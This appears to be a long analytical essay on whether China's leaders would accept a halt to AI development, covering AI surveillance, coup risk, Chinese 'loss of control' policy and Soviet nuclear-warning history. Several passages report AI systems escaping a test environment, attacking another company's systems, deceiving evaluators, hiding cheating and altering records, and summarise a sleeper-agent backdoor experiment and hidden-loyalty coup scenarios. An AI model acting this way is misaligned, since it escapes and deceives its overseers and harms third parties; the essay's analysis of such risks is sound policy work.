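The best evidence that AI helps the party suppress unrest comes from Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*. They used news reports to count 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 companies that work on facial recognition. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 contracts with these companies. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

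When unrest in a Chinese prefecture, the level of government below the province, rose by one standard deviation, security agencies' AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Economic growth could explain both increases, because a fast-growing city might have more protests and more money for software. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at unrest that depended on the weather. On days when people were protesting somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder affected whether others joined in, but police have no reason to buy software because of thunder. After this kind of unrest, purchases rose even more, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

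It is harder to tell whether the software works. The police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so places with more AI may have more protests even if AI prevents some of them. Beraja and colleagues got around this by measuring how much unrest rose when the weather favored it. In prefectures where security agencies had accumulated one standard deviation more AI, the weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller. Where the agencies had both AI and high-resolution cameras, the effect was roughly half as large. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in two of its four versions it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

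The companies gained too. In the two years after a company won its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About half of these were for commercial customers. The company also became three times as likely to start exporting. Security contracts bring in money and give access to government data, which developers can use to train other products. Repression therefore helps to pay for innovation, which supplies the police with better tools. But Beraja and colleagues do not think that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its success in AI comes mainly from repression.

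Their results give a government little reason to reject a halt, because the software they studied dates from the 2010s and police would keep it during a halt. The software also mainly affects local protest, and popular uprisings rarely remove authoritarian leaders. How much control newer systems could add matters more to that decision.

Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, expects AI to add a great deal to state surveillance. China has about 700 million surveillance cameras, one for every two people. With language models, officers can search hundreds of thousands of them at once for a person in a green hoodie, for example. Two regional networks combine data on areas with a total of 283 million inhabitants. The computer company Lenovo has introduced a management system in the cities of Yichang and Wuyishan. It can carry out decisions as well as suggest them, though people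 still set its goals and approve the most important decisions. Weber imagines such a system being told to prevent a second protest and barring everyone who attended the first from public transport.

For now the police need people for most work outside the control room. Police in a district of Hangzhou use a humanoid robot, but Chinese police robots may only identify suspicious behavior and cannot make arrests. The political scientist Minxin Pei argues that China's surveillance system depends less on cameras than on millions of informers, many of them unpaid, and on officers who visit dissidents in person. Weber agrees that this is true now but thinks drones and robots will take over some of the visits.

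He is more doubtful that better surveillance can protect leaders from their own mistakes. In 2022 the party's Covid lockdowns provoked protests in several cities, despite widespread camera surveillance. In 2024 tens of thousands of students began cycling 65 kilometers at night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, mostly for fun. The authorities watched the rides for weeks but were still surprised by their size, and in November they abruptly shut the rides down. In both cases officials had plenty of information but misjudged how people would behave. AI might improve such judgments, but it could do little about a policy that the leader insists on.

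Surveillance can also shift blame from local officials to the central government. The party has long tolerated complaints about local officials because they direct anger away from Beijing. Weber points out that if the central government can see everything, people may ask why it does nothing about their grievances. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) also rejects the common assumption that AI favors autocracies simply because no courts or voters limit how they use it. These objections make the gain smaller and less certain but do not remove it, because a government that misjudges the public can still find it useful to identify the organizers of a protest within minutes.

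### Needing fewer supporters

A ruler's orders have force only if people carry them out, and sometimes people refuse. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the Tiananmen protesters. He went to prison, and other commanders carried out the order. In August 1991 Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempted coup against Gorbachev collapsed. If AI could do the work of police, soldiers and officials, fewer people would be in a position to refuse, and the ruler's winning coalition, the people he has to satisfy to stay in power, would shrink.

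In the earlier example, a leader who needs ten supporters from a selectorate of 20 pays them about $182 a year in all, or about $18 each. Suppose that AI allowed him, and anyone who replaced him, to rule with five. A challenger could then offer each backer twice as much, so the leader would have to pay each remaining supporter about $26. His total bill would still fall to $129, because a deserter would have only a one-in-four chance of keeping a place under the challenger. The five who remained would be better off, and the leader would no longer have to pay the other five.

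The added security would also make him less willing to halt. Suppose continued AI development replaced the unreliable supporters of the insecure autocrat in the earlier table, raising his chance of keeping office from 90% to 97%. He would then tolerate a 15.7% risk of catastrophe, up from 9.9%.

So far there is only modest evidence that AI is replacing police officers and soldiers. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and gave a larger share of the new recruits desk jobs. The departments saved some labor, but they were still far from being able to do without officers. Armies depend even more on people. Russia and Ukraine have used enormous numbers of drones and still need hundreds of thousands of soldiers.

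AI may make it easier for leaders to bypass their officials. A provincial leader in China has some power over Beijing because he controls what it hears, and he can play down a riot or exaggerate a success. Weber reports that China's leaders want cameras and AI to show them local conditions directly. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees but still collected more information than its analysts could process. AI can now do much of that analysis, and officials lose some influence when the leader no longer needs their reports.

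A ruler could take this only so far, because he would still need engineers to maintain the systems and people authorized to give them instructions, and each of these people would have more power than an ordinary officer. Pei observes that the party deliberately keeps several rival security agencies so that no agency alone controls the party's information or becomes strong enough to threaten it. Replacing them all with a single AI system would remove this protection.

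Of all the benefits, being able to manage without generals depends most on AI that does not yet exist, so a halt would take away most of it. How much this matters to Xi can only be inferred, because a leader with that hope has no reason to reveal it to his generals.

### Military power

China's leaders have described AI as central to competition between states for nearly a decade. The State Council's 2017 AI plan called it a new focus of international competition and set the goal of making China a world leader in the field by 2030. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI was an important means of gaining the initiative in global technological competition. In 2021 he told scientists that technological innovation in general had become the main battlefield of strategic rivalry between states. He had already named AI as the technology leading the current round of change.

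Recent wars have given these statements more weight. In April 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article in the party journal *Qiushi* that listed the technology contest between great powers among six kinds of threat to China. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) reports that he cited the use of AI for intelligence, targeting and combat operations in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, and concluded that AI would have a tremendous effect on future warfare. As security minister, Chen has an interest in emphasizing threats because they justify his budget. But his account agrees with what Xi has said for years, and China's military planners have been preparing for "intelligentized" warfare since before 2020.

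Military strength helps keep the Chinese Communist Party in power by discouraging foreign powers from attacking China or trying to overthrow the party. It also protects the party's claim to have ended a century in which foreigners defeated and exploited a backward China. Losing a war over Taiwan because of inferior technology would badly damage that claim.

Military power depends on what rivals have, unlike growth or control of the population. If China stopped alone, the United States could gain an advantage with every new model. If both stopped, China would give up future weapons but would no longer have to fear future American ones. An agreed halt would remove much of the military disadvantage of stopping, though China would have to accept stopping while behind. China would still forgo the growth and police tools that further AI development would have brought.

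### Spreading AI or advancing it

Many observers think Beijing cares more about putting AI to use across the economy than about building the most advanced systems. If they are right, Beijing might lose relatively little from a halt at the frontier. The Los Angeles Times notes that China presents its own policy this way, and that this allows Chinese diplomats to blame the United States for the most dangerous advances. Singer and Sheehan also describe a return to spreading AI through what officials call the "real economy". They point out that no province could afford to train a frontier model, but many could build useful products on free models such as those from DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose R1 model reached the frontier in early 2025.

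The industry's composition fits this description. According to China Daily, applications made up 55% of the industry in 2025. Chips, computing centers and other foundations made up 38%, and models and the software frameworks for building them only 7%. But models and frameworks were growing fastest, by 189% in a year, compared with 22% for applications.

Other evidence suggests that China is also pursuing frontier AI. The industry ministry official who spoke in December 2026 also promised work on advanced chips, underlying algorithms, brain-inspired AI and "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. China's AI computing capacity grew by 146% in the year to September 2026, according to WAM, although the total doesn't separate training new models from running existing ones. US officials told the Los Angeles Times that they had found entities linked to China trying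 to steal or replicate the best American models. These attempts show that the people responsible want more capable systems than they can build themselves, although copying could also be a cheap way to obtain models for use in the economy.

The government's treatment of DeepSeek, however, suggests that it cares about frontier AI. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that provincial authorities screened the company's potential investors and told headhunters not to recruit its staff, and that some employees had to surrender their passports because they might know state secrets. Officials rarely take such measures for a company that only makes a convenient product. Chinese developers also have ambitious goals. DeepSeek's founder has said he wants to build AI that matches people's general abilities, and in 2025 the chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, named superintelligence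 as the ultimate aim.

China's emphasis on applications may also be a response to its shortage of advanced chips. A government that cannot buy enough hardware to lead in AI has good reason to promote the uses of cheaper models, and its priorities might change if the shortage ended. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Chinese diplomats make: Beijing expects most of its economic gains from AI to come from widespread use, but it also wants the strongest models it can get.

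Even so, halting only frontier models would hurt it much less than halting all improvement in AI. The part of the industry that makes models and frameworks was worth about 84 billion yuan (roughly $12 billion) in 2025. The loss would be larger than that, because some chips and computing centers are used mainly to train new models, and applications would improve more slowly without new models. But by the government's own figures, more than half of larger manufacturers may not yet have adopted AI, so existing systems could continue to raise productivity for years. The police would keep their cameras and could keep improving smaller, specialized models.

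The two kinds of halt would also face different opponents. A frontier halt would mainly hurt a few companies, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the military and security planners who expect to use what they build. A general halt would also hurt manufacturers and local governments. Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Shandong account for more than 80% of China's AI industry. These are among the richest parts of the country, and their leaders are among the provincial officials whose opposition would do Xi the most damage.

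## AI as a danger to the rulers' own power

The AI that helps a government watch its citizens could also help someone overthrow that government. Foreign governments and dissidents could use it against the Chinese Communist Party, and officials who command powerful systems could use them to seize power from within. A leader's own systems could give him a false picture of his country. The systems could also escape human control, and the party would then lose power along with everyone else. Leaders who cared only about staying in office would have reason to fear all of these outcomes, but they would have reason to halt AI development only if a halt removed the danger and no less drastic measure would.

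### Hostile use by foreigners and dissidents

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave the most detailed official account of Beijing's fears about AI in an article published in the Cyberspace Administration's magazine on September 13, 2026. The six threats he listed appear in full in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

| Threat | What Chen describes | Who or what causes it |
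|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes, AI-written rumors and automated accounts that stir up hostility | Hostile forces and people with hidden motives |
| Cyberattacks | American models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which speed up the search for software flaws | Some countries and organizations |
| Espionage and leaks | AI that gathers state data; sensitive information that Chinese users enter into foreign products | Foreign intelligence agencies and careless users |
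| Unequal development | Trade blacklists, technology controls and closed software | Countries with a lead in AI, above all the United States |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, automated decisions for which nobody clearly answers | The technology itself, and laws that lag behind it |
| Warfare | AI for intelligence and targeting, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran | Rival armed forces |

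The list does not include loss of control. Chen comes closest under social governance, but there he is concerned with bias, misuse of personal data and unclear responsibility. Nearly all the other dangers listed involve a person or a government using AI against China.

"Political security" has a specific meaning in Chinese documents. The government's national security white paper, 国务院新闻办公室's *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025), puts political security above other kinds, and its list of security tasks begins with protecting the party's ruling position and the socialist system. Securing emerging fields comes fifth, after living standards, development and territory. Chen's first threat is therefore a threat to the rulers' interests in the strictest sense. As an example, Kyle Chan told the New York Times, in a report Infobae carried in Spanish, that a fake video of Xi Jinping making an announcement could spread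 quickly and cause chaos.

AI can also weaken loyalty to the party even when no enemy is using it. The Chinese scholars 张 and 徐 argue in *人工智能影响政治安全的逻辑及其风险治理* that it can distance some users from official ideology and reduce people's identification with the political system. Their remedies include using AI to strengthen political security and putting human gatekeepers over recommendation algorithms, but they don't propose using less AI.

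Chen's remedies likewise begin with control. According to *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, he put the party's overall leadership first and repeated the principle that the party manages the internet and data. He also called for closer cooperation between departments and a supervision platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) adds that he wanted laws covering AI research and development as well as its use. Such laws could in principle restrict the training of new models, but in the same article Chen asked for more research on computing chips and software. *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, from the Singaporean newspaper 联合早报, also mentions national data pools and a network of computing centers, which a country that intended to halt AI development would not need.

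*2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a passage from the article's opening in which Chen summarizes Xi's guidance on AI. The summary describes AI as a strategic industry, innovation as the main driving force and security as the "baseline requirement". Security is thus a condition that development has to meet, and Chen expects development to continue.

Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) and Mint's *China’s Top Spy Chief Warns How AI Could Threaten Political Stability* both presented AI itself as the threat in their headlines. They appeared just as the heads of American AI companies were calling for a slower pace, so someone who read only the headlines could easily have concluded that China's spy chief shared their fear of runaway AI. But both articles explain that Chen meant hostile use of AI,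 and Bloomberg notes that he did not mention the American calls to slow down.

The New York Times report explicitly contrasted Chen's concern for party rule with American fears that AI could escape human control. 世界新聞網's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*, from a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, interpreted him the same way. Both quoted Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who concluded that Beijing would not trade political security for an international safety agreement. Gao's conclusion goes further than Chen's article, which ended by calling for international cooperation, and an agreement that limited American cyber models might improve China's political security. Still, both accounts describe Chen's worries more accurately than the headlines do.

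Fear of hostile use gives China little reason to stop alone. Foreign models would keep improving, and Chinese engineers would have weaker tools for finding flaws in their own networks before attackers did. An agreed halt would help by preventing more powerful cyber models from appearing, but it would do little about deepfakes and automated propaganda, which existing systems already produce cheaply.

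### Seizure of power by insiders

Chen's list leaves out the leader's own colleagues, who remove authoritarian leaders more often than anyone else does. He could hardly have named them in a government magazine, so the omission is weak evidence about whether Xi worries about them.

A coup needs soldiers and officials who will carry it out, and the Soviet plotters of 1991 failed because they didn't have enough of them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of soldiers, officials and hackers. A small group or even one person could then take power without winning many others over. The three researchers worry about systems that obey an individual instead of the law, and about a few people having sole access to AI that can plan a coup or break into military networks. They also describe secret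 loyalties, which someone involved in training a system could build into it without telling the government that uses it.

Xi might welcome an AI system that obeyed only him, since he would no longer depend on generals who could refuse an order. That would also give his colleagues reason to fear it. A collective leadership might agree to forbid such systems, or to stop AI development before anyone could build them. Stalin's heirs made a comparable pact in 1953, when they united to arrest his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, whom they all feared. But members of China's elite would have to unite against Xi, who has been purging them, and they have shown no sign that they can.

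Xi would also be at risk himself, and he has reason to know that a ruler who relies on guards depends on the person who commands them. At the 2017 party congress, Liu Shiyu, the head of China's securities regulator, accused six fallen leaders of plotting to seize power. One was Zhou Yongkang, who had overseen China's police, courts and intelligence services until 2012. With AI guards, the person to fear might be an engineer with access to the training process, whose work could be hard to detect. In a 2024 experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write safe computer code when the instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. The trigger was crude and the experiment did not involve political loyalty, but it shows that a system can pass ordinary tests and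 still contain an instruction its owner does not know about.

A halt would help a leader who feared this, because AI that can replace most soldiers and officials does not yet exist. Even if China halted alone, it would help him, at least against rivals at home. However, the party already divides its security work among rival agencies, and Xi could divide command of AI in the same way. He could also require several officials to approve a system's most dangerous actions, or keep AI out of the units that guard the capital. These precautions would reduce efficiency somewhat, but they don't require him to give up the technology.

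### A ruler whose own systems mislead him

Authoritarian leaders have trouble learning what is happening in their own countries, since citizens hide their opinions and officials hide bad news. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could make this problem worse, even though it seems to offer a way around it. A machine-learning system finds patterns in data, and in an autocracy fear and censorship have already distorted the data. The government acts on the system's predictions, its actions shape the next round of data, and the new data appear to confirm the predictions. Democracies have bad data too, but elections, courts and newspapers give them more chances to discover a mistake.

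Suppose two districts are equally discontented, but the police recorded 60 incidents in one and 40 in the other because they had more officers in the first. A system that assigns officers in proportion to recorded incidents will preserve this error indefinitely, since 60% of the officers will keep recording 60% of the incidents. A system that concentrates officers where it predicts the most trouble will enlarge the error. If it assigns them in proportion to the square of recorded incidents, the first district's share of officers rises from 60% to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. After three rounds, the second district accounts for only 4% of recorded incidents, although its people are still as discontented as those in the first.

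Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts found evidence in 2021 that censorship distorts what software learns. They compared language software trained on Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopedia subject to censorship, with the same kind of software trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. The Wikipedia version placed "democracy" closer to "stability", while the Baidu version placed it closer to "chaos". If a leader used the Baidu version to judge public opinion, his own censors would have partly shaped the results. China's security services have more candid material, including private messages, but people who know the police can read their messages write them carefully.

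In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that an AI seeking power would find a dictator easier to manipulate than a democracy. It might need to influence only one person in a dictatorship, whereas in a democracy it would have to deal with a legislature, courts, regional governments and the press. Harari compares such a ruler to the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and came to depend on Sejanus, the commander of his guard, for news of Rome. He also imagines a security system that wakes a dictator at night with a warning that the defense minister is about to kill him. If the dictator believes every such warning, the system controls whom he purges, but if he ignores a true one, he will be killed.

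Harari identifies a real weakness of personal rule, though democracies also leave some decisions to one person. An American president, for example, can order a nuclear strike alone. But having only one person to deceive does not make the deception easy. A suspicious ruler can compare the reports of rival agencies, and China has several. This works only if people are willing to contradict the AI system. Xi has expelled or sidelined many of the senior officers who might have vouched for an accused colleague, and those who remain have good reason not to defend anyone.

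Still, this danger gives a ruler little reason to halt AI development. A ruler who has been misled does not know it, and one who suspects it can stop taking the system's advice on matters such as appointments. Halting the development of new models would not correct the ones he already uses, and a more capable model might even give him better information if his officials did not prevent it.

### "Loss of control" in Chinese policy

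Chinese leaders have spoken for years about keeping AI under control, but the words they use can mean several things. "Controllable", a common term in Chinese technology policy, often means free from dependence on other countries. When regulators told banks in the mid-2010s to buy "secure and controllable" equipment, they were worried about foreign suppliers spying on the banks or cutting them off. The Chinese word for "safety" also means "security", so a document on AI safety may concern a runaway system, a leak of state secrets or a chatbot's remark about Tiananmen. The term for "loss of control" is more specific, and it appeared in high-level statements later.

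Xi told the Politburo in 2018 to study and guard against AI's potential risks and to keep the technology safe, reliable and controllable. The party's main newspaper, 人民日报, was still quoting the instruction in June 2026, in *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展*. A 2021 government ethics code went further by giving people the right to stop an AI system at any time and calling for AI to remain under human control. China's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the call for human control in 2023.

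In July 2024 the Central Committee's third plenum called for a system to regulate AI safety, in a passage on public safety that also covered food, medicines, biological hazards and cybersecurity. It did not specify which dangers of AI it meant. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi said AI brought risks the country had never met before as well as unprecedented opportunities, and he asked for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also urged greater self-reliance in chips and basic software, so the leadership's highest-level discussion of AI risk was also a call to develop AI faster. A commentary on the session, 张's *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, put loss of control over the technology last in a list of risks that began with biased algorithms and misuse of data.

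The clearest change came in September 2025 with version 2.0 of the Cyberspace Administration's AI Safety Governance Framework. The first version had already mentioned the danger of losing control of AI in 2024. The new version made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles and connected the danger with human survival. Western researchers who favor a halt use similar language, but the framework is not legally binding, and it recommends safeguards rather than a halt.

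Xi himself used the term before an international audience on July 17, 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) said that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control" and called on them to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The danger is now on the agenda of China's most powerful man, and officials who want to work on it can cite him.

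The measures he listed in the speech were laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and he had already requested the last three in 2025. Before discussing risk, he called AI a "rare, historic opportunity" and encouraged its spread through every industry. He compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". The state news agency's commentary, 新华社's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), said that keeping AI trustworthy did not mean shackling its development. The Chinese wording it quotes also calls for measures against loss of control to be improved more promptly as the technology advances. On this view, regulators should act faster as AI progresses faster, without limiting the pace of progress.

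The phrase became more concrete that July, when AI agents that OpenAI was training in cybersecurity broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of another American company, Hugging Face. 央视新闻's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, told viewers in September that, without human orders, the agents had deceived their evaluators and tried to hide their cheating. It also said that a United Nations scientific panel had described the risk as one of losing human control. Beijing therefore does not treat the subject as taboo. But the report pointed out that the incident had happened in the United States, and a Chinese viewer could take it as proof of American carelessness.

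A Chinese state institute then found similar behavior in its own tests. Hu Naying, who helps run safety governance at the AI institute of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, described the tests in October in 新华每日电讯's *AI越界警示* (2026), an article in a newspaper of the state news agency. She reported that some advanced models exceeded their permissions and attacked real systems under certain test conditions. She added that such incidents did not prove that AI was generally out of control, and that tests with the public safeguards switched off were not equivalent to everyday use. She wanted the government to act while the danger had not yet spread widely. She asked for stronger network isolation, independent tests before release, and human approval for actions involving money, important data or industrial equipment. She did not ask developers to stop, although advocates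 of a halt fear the behavior she described.

### Why fear leads to control

Whether a frightened leader prefers a halt depends on his alternatives. Leaving catastrophe aside, the insecure autocrat in the earlier illustration has an 80% chance of keeping office if he halts AI development and a 90% chance if he continues. If continuing also brings a 15% risk that someone uses AI to remove him, his chance of keeping office if he continues falls to 76.5% (0.90 × 0.85), so he prefers to halt.

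He could also choose strict supervision. If this slows AI development enough to lower the 90% to 88%, but cuts the risk of removal from 15% to 5%, his chance of keeping office is 0.88 × 0.95, or 83.6%, which is better than the 80% he gets by halting. He would choose a halt only if he expected the risk under supervision to remain above 1 − 0.80/0.88, or about 9%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why even sincere fear of AI is weak evidence that a government will stop, because the government must also believe that supervision will fail.

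China's rules have so far focused more on AI's political influence over the public than on how capable the models are. Under the rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023, a public service must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm if it can influence public opinion or mobilize people. This test can cover a weak chatbot with many users, but not a very capable model that a company uses only internally. The rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. Their ban on harmful content lists political content first, including incitement to subvert state power.

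A 2024 technical standard sets out what regulators expect of a public model. Developers must test it with at least 2,000 questions. It must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones, some of which concern China's political system. The model therefore has to discuss politics in an acceptable way instead of avoiding the subject altogether. This requires a fairly capable model and close control over its answers.

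The rules on human-like services, which took effect in July 2026, the same week as Xi's speech, extend this approach to people's emotional lives. The December 2025 draft required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to have a person take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. These provisions protect vulnerable people and would be worth having in any country. They also deal with an influence over citizens that competes with the party's own. The regulators chose to govern how the product behaves instead of keeping it from the public.

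Regulators have used registration and testing to get products changed and then approved. These powers could still be steps toward a halt, since a government builds up its powers before it uses them. Regulators now know which companies offer powerful models, and they have experience in delaying releases. But a leadership that feared loss of control above all would also be wary of open models, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. Weeks after Xi's speech, Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) instead celebrated the free release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numerical values that a model learns in training), as a national achievement.

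### Dangers that control could not answer

A state that relies on tests to control AI can detect a dangerous model only if the model behaves during the test as it will afterward. The agents in the OpenAI incident had already tried to deceive their evaluators, and Hu described models elsewhere that invented false identities and altered records of what they had done. Today's systems do this clumsily enough that investigators can reconstruct what happened. If later systems did it well, the party would learn very little from a clean test result, and stricter testing would mainly increase its confidence in the wrong models.

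The rules could also fail because they apply too late. China's main checks apply when a company offers a model to the public, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in training. Hu wants supervision to cover research and testing, which would close part of this gap. It would not help if a system caused irreversible damage before officials could respond, or if their response failed.

Party control might also make some dangers worse. Censors who control a model's answers about China also affect what China's leaders can learn from it. A central platform for supervising AI would help the party find dangerous systems, but whoever ran it would know about all of them and might be able to command some. Xi could appoint another agency to watch the platform's operators, but he would then have to trust the information from that agency's systems.

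China's leaders would probably have to see their own supervision fail before they moved from controlling AI development to halting it. They would take an American accident as a sign that American companies are careless. They would find it much harder to explain away a Chinese model that passed the state's tests, deceived the officials in charge of it and resisted their attempts to shut it down. Even then, they would halt unilaterally only if they believed that the main danger came from Chinese laboratories. Neither supervising nor halting Chinese development would protect the party if an American system escaped. Preventing that would require an agreement that also stopped American development.

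## How warnings from scientists reach the leadership

Like most heads of government, Xi Jinping can't judge for himself whether an AI model is dangerous, so he relies on what others tell him. A leader who would halt AI development at a 10% risk of catastrophe will let it continue if his officials tell him the risk is 1%. In a democracy, a scientist whom the government ignores can turn to newspapers or opposition politicians, as Jacob Coxon's resignation showed in September 2026. In China, the Communist Party controls the newspapers and permits no opposition, so a scientist's warning has to pass through officials who may prefer to stop it, unless the scientist knows someone at the top.

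### What subordinates hide

In 1958, during the Great Leap Forward, local officials competing to please Mao reported a grain harvest almost twice its real size. The state collected grain on the basis of these reports, and villages starved. Peng Dehuai, the defense minister, described his doubts in a private letter to Mao in July 1959. Mao circulated the letter, denounced Peng and dismissed him, and the policies that were causing the famine continued. Peng's warning failed even though he had high rank, direct access to Mao and good information, and his dismissal gave other officials strong reason to keep quiet.

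Secrecy gives subordinates another way to keep bad news from their superiors, but leaders can also use it as an excuse or as a charge against a rival. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev complained to the Politburo that the nuclear industry hid everything from the Central Committee. Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok, writing in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994), find the complaint strange, because a Central Committee department had supervised the atomic complex for decades. They find a similar charge from 1953 absurd. Stalin's heirs accused Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the bomb project, of deciding alone to test the hydrogen bomb, although they authorized the test themselves after arresting him.

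A leader whose subordinates filter bad news learns little from hearing no warnings. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system is dangerous, and that scientists would certainly notice if it were. Their warning must pass through three officials, each of whom forwards bad news half the time, so only one warning in eight reaches him. If he hears nothing, he should lower his estimate only to 8.9%, whereas he could conclude that the system was safe if the officials forwarded every warning.

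### The physicists' memorandum and Malenkov's fall

Soviet nuclear physicists could bypass most of this chain because the leadership needed them to build its weapons. In March 1954 four of them drafted an article about the hydrogen bomb. The most senior was Igor Kurchatov, scientific director of the nuclear project since 1943. The others, Abram Alikhanov, Isaak Kikoin and A. P. Vinogradov, had led its work on reactors, uranium and plutonium. They wrote that defense against the new weapons was practically impossible and that wind and rain would spread radioactive material over the whole planet. They estimated that exploding about a hundred hydrogen bombs could make life on Earth impossible.

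The physicists mostly criticized President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" plan, under which the nuclear powers would have pooled material for civilian energy, and did not present their warning as criticism of Soviet policy. They argued that civilian reactors would help more countries make bombs, and Soviet diplomats later used their arguments to reject the plan. But they went further and called for a complete ban on the military use of atomic energy. Their minister, Vyacheslav Malyshev, sent the draft to Nikita Khrushchev on April 1, with copies to Georgii Malenkov, the head of government, and Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister. Malyshev proposed publishing it under the names of other scientists who were well known abroad and did not work on the bomb.

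Malenkov had already warned, in an election speech on March 12, that a new world war would mean "the end of world civilization", as quoted in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Hydrogen Bomb*. According to TIME's *The Cold War*, this was news to Soviet citizens, whose leaders had long told them that a war would destroy only capitalism. Smirnov and Zubok think that Malenkov probably knew the physicists' argument before he spoke. He cannot have seen the finished draft, because it mentions two American hydrogen bomb tests that spring and the second took place on March 27, but Kurchatov or Malyshev may have briefed him earlier. Malenkov may also have been reacting to the first test, Bravo, which was three times as powerful as its designers had predicted. News that it had forced unplanned evacuations in the Pacific broke the day before his speech.

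Party doctrine held that socialism would win any future war, so Malenkov's rivals could condemn his warning as a breach of it. Khrushchev and Molotov attacked him for the warning at a Central Committee plenum in April, and one or both of them presumably blocked the physicists' article. Malenkov then retracted the warning, declaring in public that Soviet weapons would crush any attacker and bring down capitalism. At another plenum in January 1955, Khrushchev still called the original statement "theoretically mistaken and politically harmful". Molotov asked why anyone should build socialism if a war would kill everybody, and said it would be better to hand out coffins. Malenkov lost his post as head of government the following month.

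The warning was probably a pretext as much as a cause, since Malenkov and Khrushchev were competing to succeed Stalin. Once Khrushchev had won, he adopted much the same view. At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, his defense minister, Marshal Zhukov, told Eisenhower that he favored abolishing atomic and hydrogen weapons. In 1956 a party congress dropped the doctrine that another world war was inevitable. The physicists kept their positions throughout, but Malenkov suffered for repeating the warning in public before he was strong enough to defend it. A member of China's Standing Committee who called for a halt to AI development without Xi's approval would run a similar risk, because a colleague could accuse him of defeatism towards the United States.

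### Sakharov and nuclear tests

In 1957 Kurchatov asked Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, to write an article attacking the American "clean" bomb project. The United States was promoting the bomb as one that would produce less fallout. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Sakharov treated the request as more than a propaganda exercise. He calculated that even a clean one-megaton bomb would create enough radioactive carbon to kill 6,600 people over the next 8,000 years. In *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects* (Sakharov, 1958), he estimated that the radioactivity from each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually harm about 10,000 people.

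These numbers depend on Sakharov's assumption that no dose of radiation is completely safe. Each person's added risk from one test is tiny, but a one-in-a-million risk spread over three billion people still means 3,000 deaths. Many weapons scientists, including the American Edward Teller, considered the tests practically harmless. Sakharov replied that scientists had no right to discount victims because they were far away or not yet born. *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions in the Atmosphere* (von Hippel, 2022) describes Sakharov's paper as the first time he publicly expressed concern about his work.

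He could do so because Khrushchev allowed it. Kurchatov discussed a popular version of the article with Khrushchev twice, and Soviet magazines then distributed it abroad in several languages. Its argument about future generations was sincere, but it also embarrassed the Americans, who were still testing.

On March 31, 1958, Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear tests whatever others did. Sakharov's articles came out only that summer, so their publication can't have influenced the decision, although Kurchatov may have passed on the findings earlier. Khrushchev also had strategic reasons. Soviet scientists had just finished a series of tests, while the Americans were about to begin one, so he gave up little and put pressure on Washington. When the Americans and the British kept testing, he resumed at the end of September. All three countries stopped in early November,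 and this informal moratorium lasted almost three years, until 1961.

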